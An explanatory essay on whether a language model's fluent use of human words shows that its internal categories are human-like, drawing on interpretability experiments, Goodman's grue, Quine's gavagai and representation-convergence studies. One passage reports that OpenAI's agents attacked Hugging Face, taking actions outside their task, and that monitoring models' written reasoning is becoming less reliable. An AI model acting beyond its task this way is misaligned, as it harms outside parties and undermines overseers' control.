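# What a language model's use of human language shows about its internal representations

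## The claim and the background it needs

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on an enormous amount of human text to predict the next word. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models and write fluently on almost any topic. Internally, the models compute with long lists of numbers, and their structure is very different from a brain's. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much the fluent output reveals about those numbers, and in particular about whether a model sorts the world into the categories its words suggest.

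In this debate, a category is a way of grouping cases that a person or a model relies on, whether or not a word exists for it. Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blue and *siniy* for darker blue. English speakers use "blue" for both, though they can see the difference. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses cases like this one to distinguish having a word for something from having a representation of it.

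The sceptical argument about language models goes roughly like this:

1. People's words are good evidence of their categories, because people share a biology.
2. A transformer, the network design behind current language models, does not share that biology.
3. So a transformer's words are poor evidence of the categories it uses internally.
4. Those categories may not fit human language at all.

The inference that a model's words are poor evidence of its internal representations depends on shared biology being the only thing that makes words good evidence. If something else could also make them good evidence, such as having learned from the same texts, a transformer might have that instead. The argument's last line also goes well beyond the one before it, since the representations could be ordinary even if the words are poor evidence of them.

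The dispute is about what the numbers inside a model represent, and a person can take either side without a view on whether models are conscious.

### Three questions inside the claim

The argument runs together three questions that need different evidence.

Using a word correctly does not prove that a language model has a matching internal category. For example, a model that continues "The keys" with "are" might be tracking the grammatical subject, or it might be following a cruder rule, such as agreeing with the nearest noun. Both give the right verb. Linguists therefore test models on "The keys to the cabinet", where the nearest noun is singular and the two rules give different verbs. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe this as the gap between performance and competence. They treat success on a task as only defeasible evidence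 of the ability behind it, meaning that further facts could overturn it.

If a user asks a chat system how it reached an answer, it will usually give an explanation. That explanation is also generated text, and it could be wrong even if every category inside the model were a human one. People's explanations of their own thinking are imperfect too. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, opens with the observation that people can access only a small fraction of their own neural activity.

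It may be impossible to put the model's categories into human words, whoever describes them. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish locating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers might know where a pattern occurs, when it is active and what happens when they change it, and still be unable to say what distinction it represents.

How well a model uses human words and how closely its internal categories match ours can vary independently. A model might have fully human categories and describe them badly, or it might use the word "fish" correctly every time while relying on a distinction that nobody has a word for. The philosopher Eklund similarly argues that whether an AI system genuinely understands language is independent of how the meanings in its language relate to the meanings in ours.

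### How a transformer gets from text to a word

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, uses the phrase "So long and thanks for" as a running example. Its chapter on transformers explains how these models process the phrase.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here there are five, one per word. It then looks up each token in a table that holds one row of numbers, called a vector, for every token in its vocabulary. In the original transformer of 2017, each vector had 512 entries. Because word order matters, the simplest designs then add a second vector that encodes the token's position.

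The five vectors now pass through a stack of layers. A small version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 12 layers, and the large one has 96. Each layer does two things. In the attention step, the model compares the vector at each position with those at earlier positions, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to mix in information from the earlier positions. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", for example, attention at "it" might give the most weight to "chicken" and "road", which the pronoun could refer to. In the feedforward step, a small two-layer network processes each position separately. The layer adds the results of both steps to the vector that came in, so information accumulates from layer to layer. The vector at "for" mostly represents "for" in the early layers, but by the last layers it usually represents whatever is likely to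 follow.

An activation is one of these internal vectors, the state of the model at one layer and one position. With 96 layers and five tokens there are 480 layer outputs, and the model computes the next word directly from just one of them, the top vector at "for". Call it *h*. The model turns *h* into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W·h

*W* is a table with one row per token, each row as long as *h*. To score "all", the model multiplies the row for "all" with *h*, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Commonly *W* is the same table that turned tokens into vectors at the start. A function named softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

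p(token i) = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work this through for a toy vocabulary of four words in the same textbook's chapter on large language models. The arithmetic is the same for a real vocabulary, which is far larger.

| Next token | Score z | e^z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 3.32 | .44 |
| the | 0.9 | 2.46 | .33 |
| your | 0.1 | 1.11 | .15 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.61 | .08 |

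The program that runs the model usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities, often after adjusting them to make unlikely tokens even less likely. If it draws "all", it appends "all" to the text and runs the whole computation again on the resulting six tokens. Very different vectors *h* can give the same token the highest probability, so a single word in the output carries only a little information about the state that produced it.

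Training sets the numbers in all these tables. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives real text and computes probabilities for each next token. The training program then computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "all", with a probability of .44, the penalty is about 0.82. The program adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model on examples of instructions with good responses, and on pairs of responses that people have ranked.

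In pretraining, the penalty depends only on the model's predictions, and nobody specifies which categories the model should form. The objective that shaped a model does not fully describe what the model does, and Millière and Buckner call the mistake of assuming it does the "redescription fallacy". Researchers have to examine the trained model to find out what training produced.

### What makes an activation pattern a representation

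Engineers often use "representation" for any activation pattern that correlates with something in the input. Philosophers usually require more, and Millière and Buckner set out two main conditions. The pattern must reliably carry information about what it represents, and the model must use that information in its later computation.

Researchers commonly check for information in a model's activations by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from them. For "The keys to the cabinet", the property might be whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the information is present. But this is only a correlation, and the model may not use that information to produce its output.

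To show that a model uses information, researchers intervene by changing its activations and observing how the output changes. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study in which Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations. The model's verb agreement got worse, which showed that it had been relying on that information. A probe alone could not have established this, so interventions have become the usual test.

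A representation must also be capable of being wrong, and this requirement bears on the sceptical argument. Suppose a neural state in a frog is triggered by flies and occasionally by bees. If the state represents whatever triggers it, then its content is "fly or bee" and it is never wrong. The same problem arises for a language model. A pattern that responds to most birds and a few aeroplanes could be the human category *bird*, applied with some errors, or a non-human category applied without any, and correlations can't show which it is.

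Many philosophers explain what a state represents by its function, meaning what evolution, or in a model's case training, selected it to track. Millière and Buckner describe a test for error that assumes such a theory. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers can check whether the probe reads "plural" at that moment, then push the activation towards "singular" and leave everything else alone. If the model then writes a singular verb, that is evidence, again defeasible, that it had misrepresented the subject's number. However, the choice of theory remains open to dispute.

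### The Dallas example

The best-known demonstration of the intervention method is in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". A person would first work out that the state is Texas, which the prompt never mentions. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

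Single neurons are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated functions. So the researchers trained a replacement model, which imitates part of the original network using 30 million components called features. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them, and grouped those with related meanings. They then traced which groups influenced which others, and hypothesized that "Dallas" activates "Texas", and that "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "Austin".

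They then tested this explanation on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model gave other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it produced words that were not capitals. For the most telling test, they took the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland. When they weakened the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and strengthened the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

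So at least in this case, the model had an internal state that carried the information "Texas" and used it to work out the answer. The paper also reports shortcut reasoning alongside the two-step route, so that route is only part of the mechanism. Some substitutions needed a stronger intervention, and in those cases the injected features did not represent a US state. This weakly suggests a circuit specialized for US states.

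Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they present are the successes. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the manipulated features belong to the replacement model. The effect still appears in the original model's output, so the check is partly independent, and they treat the Dallas case as the best available standard, subject to that limit. Whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce goes into "error nodes", which the researchers cannot interpret. An approach like this is good at finding categories that people can label. If a model also had categories that people could not label, some of them might well be in the error nodes. The experiment also did not test self-report, since it never relied on the model's own account of how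 it got to Austin.

### Who holds which view

Pierucci and colleagues give the strongest form of the sceptical possibility, proposing that a model may represent and use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They separate this from looser talk of "alien" AI, which may only mean superhuman abilities, strange goals or ideas that people were unlikely to think of, all of which people could still describe. They treat the question of whether trained models contain such distinctions as empirical. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) start from the theory of meaning. They hold that the factors that fix the meanings of an AI system's states will differ to some extent from those that fix the meanings of ours, and they take seriously the idea of alien content, which humans do not or cannot express. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes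 the more modest claim that a model trained on human text does not necessarily end up with familiar human concepts.

On the other side, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that predicting language is enough to produce human-like conceptual representations. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) makes the weaker claim that models' representations often align with human ones despite the differences in architecture and learning. That is compatible with saying they don't necessarily align, so the moderates on each side disagree less than their tone suggests. They disagree about how far the overlap extends. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics in a debate over what language models can teach linguists, responds to the objection that models' linguistic structures are "irreducibly alien",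 but grants that convergence could be possible in theory and still not happen.

The forum post *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* offers a thought experiment in which an alien civilisation trains a transformer on its own internet. The resulting model might resemble the aliens, whose text it learned from, or our own language models, whose design it shares. If the text mostly determines the result, training on human text should push a model towards human categories, but if the design does, fluent English is much weaker evidence that a model has those categories. The post also allows for a third outcome, in which human brains, alien brains and both kinds of model are all alike in some important sense.

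## The case that human words can hide non-human categories

The pretraining penalty depends only on a model's predictions, so two models that give the same probabilities for every text in the training data get the same penalty, even if they compute those probabilities differently. The sceptical case starts from this fact. Pierucci and colleagues expect a model's categories to overlap largely with human ones, because human categories are prominent regularities in the text it learns from. But they see nothing in the training objective or the network design that requires every useful distinction inside the model to be one that people also draw.

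Many internal differences between models don't matter here. If an engineer shuffled the entries of the top vector *h* and the columns of *W* to match, the scores and the model's categories would stay the same. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) sorts internal representations into classes that produce the same outputs, and notes that two representations in the same class can still react differently to an intervention. The sceptic needs differences of this kind, where the outputs agree but the computation relies on something else.

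*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that current training methods tend to produce networks with several separate mechanisms for the same job, tangled up with mechanisms for unrelated jobs, rather than a single mechanism reused whenever a concept comes up. A model like that could use the word "green" correctly for paint and for vegetables without having any one category that covers both. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) adds that networks with a tidier internal organisation are rare among all those that solve a given problem. This rarity is limited evidence about trained models, since training doesn't pick solutions at random. A category split across several mechanisms also needn't be a non-human one, because people could still describe it in English if its pieces were familiar.

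### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman devised the standard example of two categories that fit all the evidence so far but lead to different predictions about the next case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines an object as *grue* if someone examined it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody did and it is blue. *Bleen* is the same with the colours swapped. Every green emerald examined so far is therefore also grue, and it supports "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green" equally well.

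Suppose two systems name the colours of gems, and let *t* be the start of 2030. System A writes "green" for green gems and "blue" for blue ones. System B writes "green" for grue gems and "blue" for bleen ones.

| Gem | First examined | System A writes | System B writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green emerald | 2025 | green | green |
| Blue sapphire | 2025 | blue | blue |
| Green emerald | 2031 | green | blue |
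| Blue sapphire | 2031 | blue | green |

Suppose each system gives a probability of .9 to the word in the table and .1 to the other colour. For the emerald from 2025, the penalty for both systems is −log .9, or about 0.11. For the emerald from 2031, which people will call "green", A's penalty is still 0.11, but B's is −log .1, or about 2.30. Training only on gems examined before 2030 could continue indefinitely without the penalties distinguishing the two systems.

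The condition can be anything that happened to hold throughout the training data, not only a date. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2026) discusses an image classifier that came to equate wolves with snow, because every wolf in its training photos stood in snow. Another system, when asked for a picture of a dumbbell, kept adding a human arm, because its training photos showed dumbbells at arm's length. In both systems, a human label came to stand for a category that people would not have chosen, and the training photos could not reveal the mismatch. Both categories can still be described in English, as "snow" and "dumbbell with an arm", so these cases show that a word can hide a different category, but not that it can hide an inexpressible one.

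Goodman argued that grue seems more contrived than green only because we start with the words "green" and "blue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define green as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen", and would think green was the contrived category. This symmetry is his answer to the objection that any sensible learner would prefer green because it is simpler. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) makes the same point, that what counts as simple depends on the language one starts with. For a neural network, simplicity depends on what its design and training make easy to represent, which need not match what is short in English.

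*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects the riddle to image networks. Tiny changes to a picture can make such a network misclassify it, and researchers attribute this weakness to features that are useful for prediction but that people cannot understand.

Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. A language model learns from an enormous written record of that human practice, but it is an open question whether learning the words also gives the model the preference for "green" over "grue".

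### Quine's rabbit

Goodman's systems eventually write different words, but W. V. O. Quine argued that two interpretations can differ even if the speaker's behaviour always fits both. In his example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains step by step, a linguist is translating a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist guesses that it means "rabbit". She has already worked out the words for yes and no, so she asks "Gavagai?" when other animals appear. The speaker says yes to a rabbit of a different colour and no to an owl, which supports her guess.

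A second linguist translates "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part". The same answers support his translation, because an undetached rabbit part is present whenever a rabbit is. He can't settle the matter just by pointing to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes would rule out "undetached rabbit part", since an ear is not a foot, but only if he has translated "is the same as" correctly. The native expression might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then a yes fits both translations. Philosophers still disagree about whether a cleverer question would work. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen the test, while Christopher Hookway argued that a translator can always adjust the rival translation to fit the new answers.

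*Concept Alignment* (2024) applies the argument to people and AI systems, concluding that sharing a practice of using words doesn't by itself give either side access to the concepts the other intends.

Quine's argument is too general to help the sceptic, though. He applied it to all speakers, including speakers of English, and concluded that there is no fact of the matter about what "gavagai" refers to. On that view a transformer's words couldn't conceal a determinate non-human meaning, because no words have determinate meanings. The sceptic can make the weaker claim that a transformer's behaviour is compatible with several hypotheses about what its words mean. But the same is true of a neighbour's behaviour, so the sceptic still needs a reason to worry more about the transformer.

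*Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (Blythe, Smith and Smith, 2014) quotes Quine's remark that, in practice, a linguist assumes the native "is enough like us to have a brief general term for rabbits". This assumption lets the linguist choose "rabbit" over "undetached rabbit part" when both translations fit the evidence equally well. The assumption is reasonable for a person, but whether it holds for a transformer is in dispute.

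Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, think the method translators use to understand a stranger might not work for AI systems. Depending on the version, the method credits the stranger with beliefs, desires or knowledge, and current AI systems may have no desires and only something like beliefs. Cappelen and Dever also deny that output in English must mean what it would mean to an English speaker. If a credit-scoring system prints "Lucie is high risk", concluding that the output means that Lucie is high risk requires a controversial argument about what fixes meaning. The system "could be using our words to express its contents". GPT-3's sentences, if they mean anything, might express complex constraints on probabilities instead of claims that are true or false. Cappelen and Dever call their work exploratory and argue only that such cases are possible.

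### How much one word carries

Even if translation were no problem, a single word would be a very small sample of what happens inside a model. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, and it reaches that maximum only if all the tokens are equally likely. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In the "So long and thanks for" example, which has a toy vocabulary of four words, an even choice would carry 2 bits, but the actual probabilities lower the average to about 1.75.

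An activation of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much as one token can carry. The model computes an activation of this size at every layer and position.

The comparison overstates the gap somewhat, since 65,536 bits is the activation's storage size. Once training has fixed the weights, an activation depends only on the tokens up to that position. After five tokens it can therefore take at most 100,000⁵ different values, or 83 bits. This is still five times as much as the next token can carry, and longer prompts widen the gap.

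A more serious objection is that the model computes a score for every token, while the calculation counts only the one token that the program picks. In a very small model, the top vector might have just two numbers, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and the vocabulary might have three tokens, with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in *W*. The scores are then *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₁ + *h*₂. Someone who knows only that the third token scored highest can infer only that both numbers are positive, but with all three scores they can read off *h*₁ and *h*₂ exactly. The three probabilities are also enough, because log(p₃/p₁) = *h*₂ and log(p₃/p₂) = *h*₁.

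This also works at full size. With 100,000 scores and 4,096 unknowns, there are far more equations than needed, so the scores normally determine the top vector, apart from rounding and any rescaling that the model applies just before the last step.

But *W* multiplies only the top vector. Recovering the earlier layers would require undoing the attention and feedforward steps, and different earlier states can in principle lead to the same top vector. People who use a chat system also usually see only the words. Even with a recovered vector, which is a list of 4,096 numbers, someone would still have to work out what distinctions the model draws with those numbers.

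### Alien text and an "alien mind"

*LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, a forum post by Max H, argues that a system can predict something well without working the way that thing works. For example, a programmer can predict the output of a short Python program in her head without translating it into machine code and executing the instructions one at a time, as a computer does.

The post imagines a transformer trained on alien text. If that model resembled the aliens, the words of a transformer trained on human text would be decent evidence of its categories. If it instead resembled our own language models, two models could sort the world in much the same way while writing in languages with nothing in common.

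If people, aliens and both models all had similar categories, a model's words would also be good evidence of its categories, but the reason would be something all four share, perhaps the structure of the world they deal with. We would then recognize the alien model's categories even though its training text was unfamiliar.

The answer could also differ for categories and procedures. A transformer might learn its categories from the text but compute in a way that comes from its design. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds ordinary numbers by a method that schools don't teach. The post is mostly about procedures, so Max H could be right about those without showing as much about categories as the title suggests.

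Language models often make the mistakes a distracted person would make. Max H also discounts this as evidence of similarity, attributing it to a similar level of skill at the task, since there are many ways to get a wrong answer. One commenter suggested instead that a model's predictions and people's snap judgements may be the same sort of process, and proposed training a person and a transformer on the same unfamiliar stream of data to check whether the same parts of the continuation surprise both. Another commenter listed studies that match language models to brain recordings. Max H replied that those studies concern the parts of the brain that process language, whereas the post was about human thinking as a whole. The post's examples come from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model now several generations old, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

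People also call AI "alien" without meaning that it has categories human words can't express. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes of "an alien intellect exceeding our own". He means that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, so nobody can assume that it holds human principles or extends them to new situations as a person would. Pierucci and colleagues similarly read him as describing where the intelligence comes from and what it can do.

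Pachocki in fact relies considerably on models' words. OpenAI mainly checks how its models generalize by monitoring the reasoning they write out before answering, although he reports that this is becoming less reliable.

His worry about new situations has the same structure as the grue example. He cites the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents respected a boundary against social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), but they took other actions outside their task that went against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings. So their training had covered some cases and not others. But that could also happen to a system whose categories were all human, if it weighted them differently than its developers intended.

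### What millions of contexts rule out

A language model learns the word "green" from far more passages than the handful of utterances Quine's linguist hears, and it has to use the word correctly in many different contexts. Novels set in 2050 have green grass, so a model that switched its use of "green" at the start of 2030 would already have predicted those passages badly in training. It also has to predict what people write about mixing yellow and blue paint, and about unripe fruit. A rival category would have to get all of this right to go unnoticed. This is the main reply to the sceptic, and it rules out most of the rivals that philosophers invent.

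Blythe and colleagues analysed a mathematical model of an idealised person learning a word. Each time the learner hears the word, the situation suggests a possibly infinite set of meanings. The true meaning is always in the set, and every other meaning has some chance of being absent. The learner keeps only the meanings that have been in every set so far. Blythe and colleagues show that the learner can narrow these down to the true meaning in finite time, given some ranking of which meanings are plausible, even an extremely weak one.

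As a simplification, suppose that a rival category fits each randomly chosen context with probability *q*, independently of the others. The probability that it fits all *n* contexts is then *q*ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as *n* grows unless *q* is close to 1.

| Chance that the rival fits one context | Chance that it fits 100 | Chance that it fits 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | practically 0 |
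| 0.999999 | 99.99% | 37% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

A rival category that fails in one context out of ten is ruled out almost immediately, but one that fails once in a million contexts has a better than one-in-three chance of surviving a million of them. Real training is also less strict than this, because it lowers an average penalty rather than discarding a category at its first mistake. Real text is repetitive too, so a million passages may contain far fewer than a million independent tests. The reply is therefore strong for common words in ordinary contexts and weaker for unusual ones. It doesn't rule out rivals that rely on a condition that held throughout the training data, like the snow behind the wolves.

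More text also can't rule out a rival meaning that always fits. Blythe and colleagues accept Quine's point that if two meanings apply in exactly the same situations, no number of exposures will let a learner tell them apart, so the learner has to treat one as more plausible. People can rank "rabbit" above "undetached rabbit part" because they assume that other people think as they do. Anything like a ranking in a transformer comes from whatever its design and training make easy to represent, and its outputs don't reveal what that is.

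Unlike Quine's linguist, researchers can look inside the speaker and alter its workings. If a model had separate mechanisms for green paint and green vegetables, disabling one should leave its talk about the other intact, even if its normal output gave no hint of the division. But Pierucci and colleagues argue that this kind of research is biased towards familiar results. A probe needs labels chosen by a researcher, and even when a method finds patterns without labels, researchers commonly judge it by whether people can name those patterns. Pierucci and colleagues compare the lack of non-human categories in published findings to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have seen no sign of alien life in such a vast universe. They think this lack may reflect where researchers have been looking.

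## The case that learning human language produces human-like categories

People wrote nearly all the text that language models learn from, and their categories influenced which words they chose. Someone who thinks of penguins as birds will write about their beaks and eggs, and may remark that they can't fly. A model will predict such passages better if something in its activations groups penguins with other birds. The main argument against the sceptic is therefore that training a model to predict human text pushes it towards the categories that helped shape that text.

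Categories can reduce how much a model has to store. Suppose there are 1,000 animal nouns and 500 phrases, such as "laid an egg", that either suit an animal or don't. A model that stored every combination separately would need 500,000 entries. But if the phrases people use with an animal depend on which of 20 kinds it is, the model needs only 11,000 entries, 1,000 for the kind of each noun and 10,000 for the phrases that suit each kind (20 × 500). It could also predict which phrases suit a rare animal after inferring its kind from a few sentences. Exceptions, such as penguins being unable to fly, would need some extra entries, but far fewer than the 489,000 saved.

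*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives three more general reasons to expect different networks to end up with similar representations. First, each additional task a network has to perform rules out some representations, and predicting text amounts to a great many tasks. Second, larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, if there is one. Third, networks tend towards simple ways of fitting their data, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency is stronger in larger networks.

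They need the third reason because, as they acknowledge, two networks can fit the same data and still represent it differently, which was the sceptic's original objection. But what is simple for a network depends on its design, so a shared preference for simplicity is a better reason to expect networks' representations to match each other than to match people's.

### Natural abstraction

The prediction argument depends on people having written the text, while the natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, depends on the world they wrote about. Roughly, the hypothesis is that the world is structured so that very different learners will arrive at many of the same categories. For example, anyone who learns that an object is a tree can predict that it has roots and will be in the same place tomorrow, and those predictions are as useful to an alien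 or a machine as to a person.

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, describes the hypothesis in terms of translation. If it basically holds, most human concepts can be translated faithfully and robustly into a strong AI's internal terms, and the translations aren't extremely long. If it fails badly, the translation of an ordinary concept might be too long to fit in the system. Wentworth thinks no one could reliably instruct such a system, because it couldn't represent what the instructions meant.

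In the post, Wentworth compares his views with those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Wentworth's "best guess" is that Yudkowsky rejects natural abstraction and expects AI systems to use fundamentally alien categories, at least where it matters. He quotes Yudkowsky's claim that whatever is inside GPT-3 is very likely "incredibly alien" and wouldn't translate well into human thinking. Wentworth gives a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this.

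A reply under the post, apparently from Yudkowsky, is less sweeping. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI system. He expects a worse match for categories that concern actions, and the worst for "reflective" categories such as "easy to understand", whose boundaries depend on facts about whoever is using them. A system with nothing like effort might have no such category, or it might have several for how well different methods work on a problem. On this view, the disagreement is about which human categories an AI system would share.

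Language models may do better with reflective categories than this suggests, since people constantly write about what they find easy. Another commenter on Wentworth's post argued that a system that predicts people well will represent human values, because they help it predict what people do. Similarly, knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps with predicting students' mistakes. But the commenter didn't expect the system to adopt those values. A model might likewise represent what people find easy but sort its own problems in some other way. The prediction argument therefore gives good reason to expect human categories in a language model, but weaker reason to expect the model to rely on them for everything it does.

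### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues turned the idea of a shared world into a testable hypothesis. They propose that neural networks, even with different training data and objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, a photograph of a dog and a caption about the dog are two shadows of the same thing.

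They prove a version of the claim for an idealized world in which every event has exactly one image and one description, and no two events share either. In this world, certain networks that learn which observations occur close together will end up with the following similarity between observations *a* and *b*, apart from a constant:

similarity(a, b) = log [ P(a near b) / P(a) ]

Suppose a dog is present in 1% of all observations but in 10% of those near a leash. The ratio is 10, and its logarithm is about 2.3. These frequencies are the same whether someone counts pictures or descriptions, so a vision network and a language network would learn the same similarities without sharing any data.

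Real pictures and sentences don't match up like this. A caption leaves out most of the picture, and Huh and colleagues concede that no picture easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect the amount of information that pictures and text share to limit how similar two models' representations can be. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions made language models' representations more similar to those of vision models.

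The researchers measure agreement between two models by comparing nearest neighbours. Each model turns the same items into vectors, and for each item the researchers list the *k* items whose vectors are closest in each model. An item's score is the number of neighbours that the two lists share, divided by *k*. Here is an invented example with *k* = 5.

| Model | Five nearest neighbours of "dog" |
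|---|---|
| A | puppy, wolf, cat, fox, leash |
| B | wolf, puppy, horse, cat, bone |

The lists share "puppy", "wolf" and "cat", so the score for "dog" is 3/5, or 0.6. The researchers then average the scores over all items. The method can compare models whose vectors have different lengths, because it finds neighbours within each model separately. It ignores the order of the neighbours and how far away they are.

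When Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models, the ones that could solve more tasks had more similar representations. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. Language models that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of the vision models, even though a model trained only on text has never processed a picture.

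The highest score was only 0.16, however. With ten neighbours per item, the two lists shared 1.6 on average. Two unrelated models would score about *k*/(*n* − 1) with *k* neighbours among *n* items, or roughly 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items. So the agreement is well above chance, but most of the neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a sign of major differences.

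### What survives recalibration

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Some measures compare the entire arrangement of items, and the score expected by chance rises as vectors get longer relative to the number of items. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so deeper models have more opportunities to get a high score by chance.

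To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the right images, and repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they take the score *c* that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. The calibrated score is then

(s − c) / (1 − c)

where *s* is the original score, and negative results count as zero. If the original score is 0.50 and shuffled captions often reach 0.40, the calibrated score is only about 0.17.

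Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of language and vision models. Linear CKA, a common measure of the whole arrangement, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before calibration and 0.45 afterwards. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the distances. They consider this a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis rather than a refutation, since models with fully matching arrangements would also have matching neighbours.

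The part that survived, about neighbours, is the more relevant one for a debate about categories. A model that groups penguins with birds needs to place them near other birds, but the exact distance between an orange and Bill Gates, an example from Huh and colleagues, hardly matters. However, two models can have the same neighbours for "penguin" and still draw the boundary of *bird* in different places.

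You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, dispute that the convergence is only local. The earlier comparison changed both the scale and the type of measure, because the global measures that lost their trend also compare distances or similarities numerically. For their own global measure, they link all the items in each model into a single network with the smallest total length of links, then count the links that two models share. This overlap also tends to rise with model size after calibration, and across the 204 pairs it has a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap.

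That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the two measures partly count the same thing. The link between an item and its single nearest neighbour always belongs to such a network, and these links make up at least half of the total. The result on distances is clearer. You and colleagues gave shared links less weight the more their lengths differed between the two models. At one setting, a 10% difference reduced a link's weight to about 0.39, and the global score fell to 35% of its original value. Some fall was inevitable, but the score also rose less steeply with model size as they made the penalty stricter. Models thus seem to be much more similar in which things they place near each other than in how near they place them.

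### Features shared across languages

Researchers can also look for categories that a model uses in several languages. If a model had learned only patterns tied to particular words, it might handle "small" in English and *petit* in French with separate mechanisms.

In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in different languages and traced which features (the labelled components of the replacement model from the Dallas example) became active. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active across languages. These activated features for largeness, and the model then produced the word in the language of the question. Anthropic also found that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

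Lindsey and colleagues also intervened on each part of this computation separately. They could change the request for an opposite to a request for a synonym, replace "small" with "hot", or change the language of the answer. Each intervention needed about the same strength in every language, as one would expect if the languages shared the features.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trains models on different proportions of English and other languages to test whether they translate everything into English first. Shared representations formed even when neither English nor any other language dominated the training data. Changing a small set of language features in the final layers was enough to change the output language. These results fit a model that computes an answer in a form common to several languages and selects the words late in the process.

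Grammatical categories can also be shared across languages. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) examined number, gender and tense in two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Removing only the features that were active in many languages reduced a classifier's accuracy on these properties to near chance. So the classifier depended on the shared features, and any remaining language-specific features couldn't replace them.

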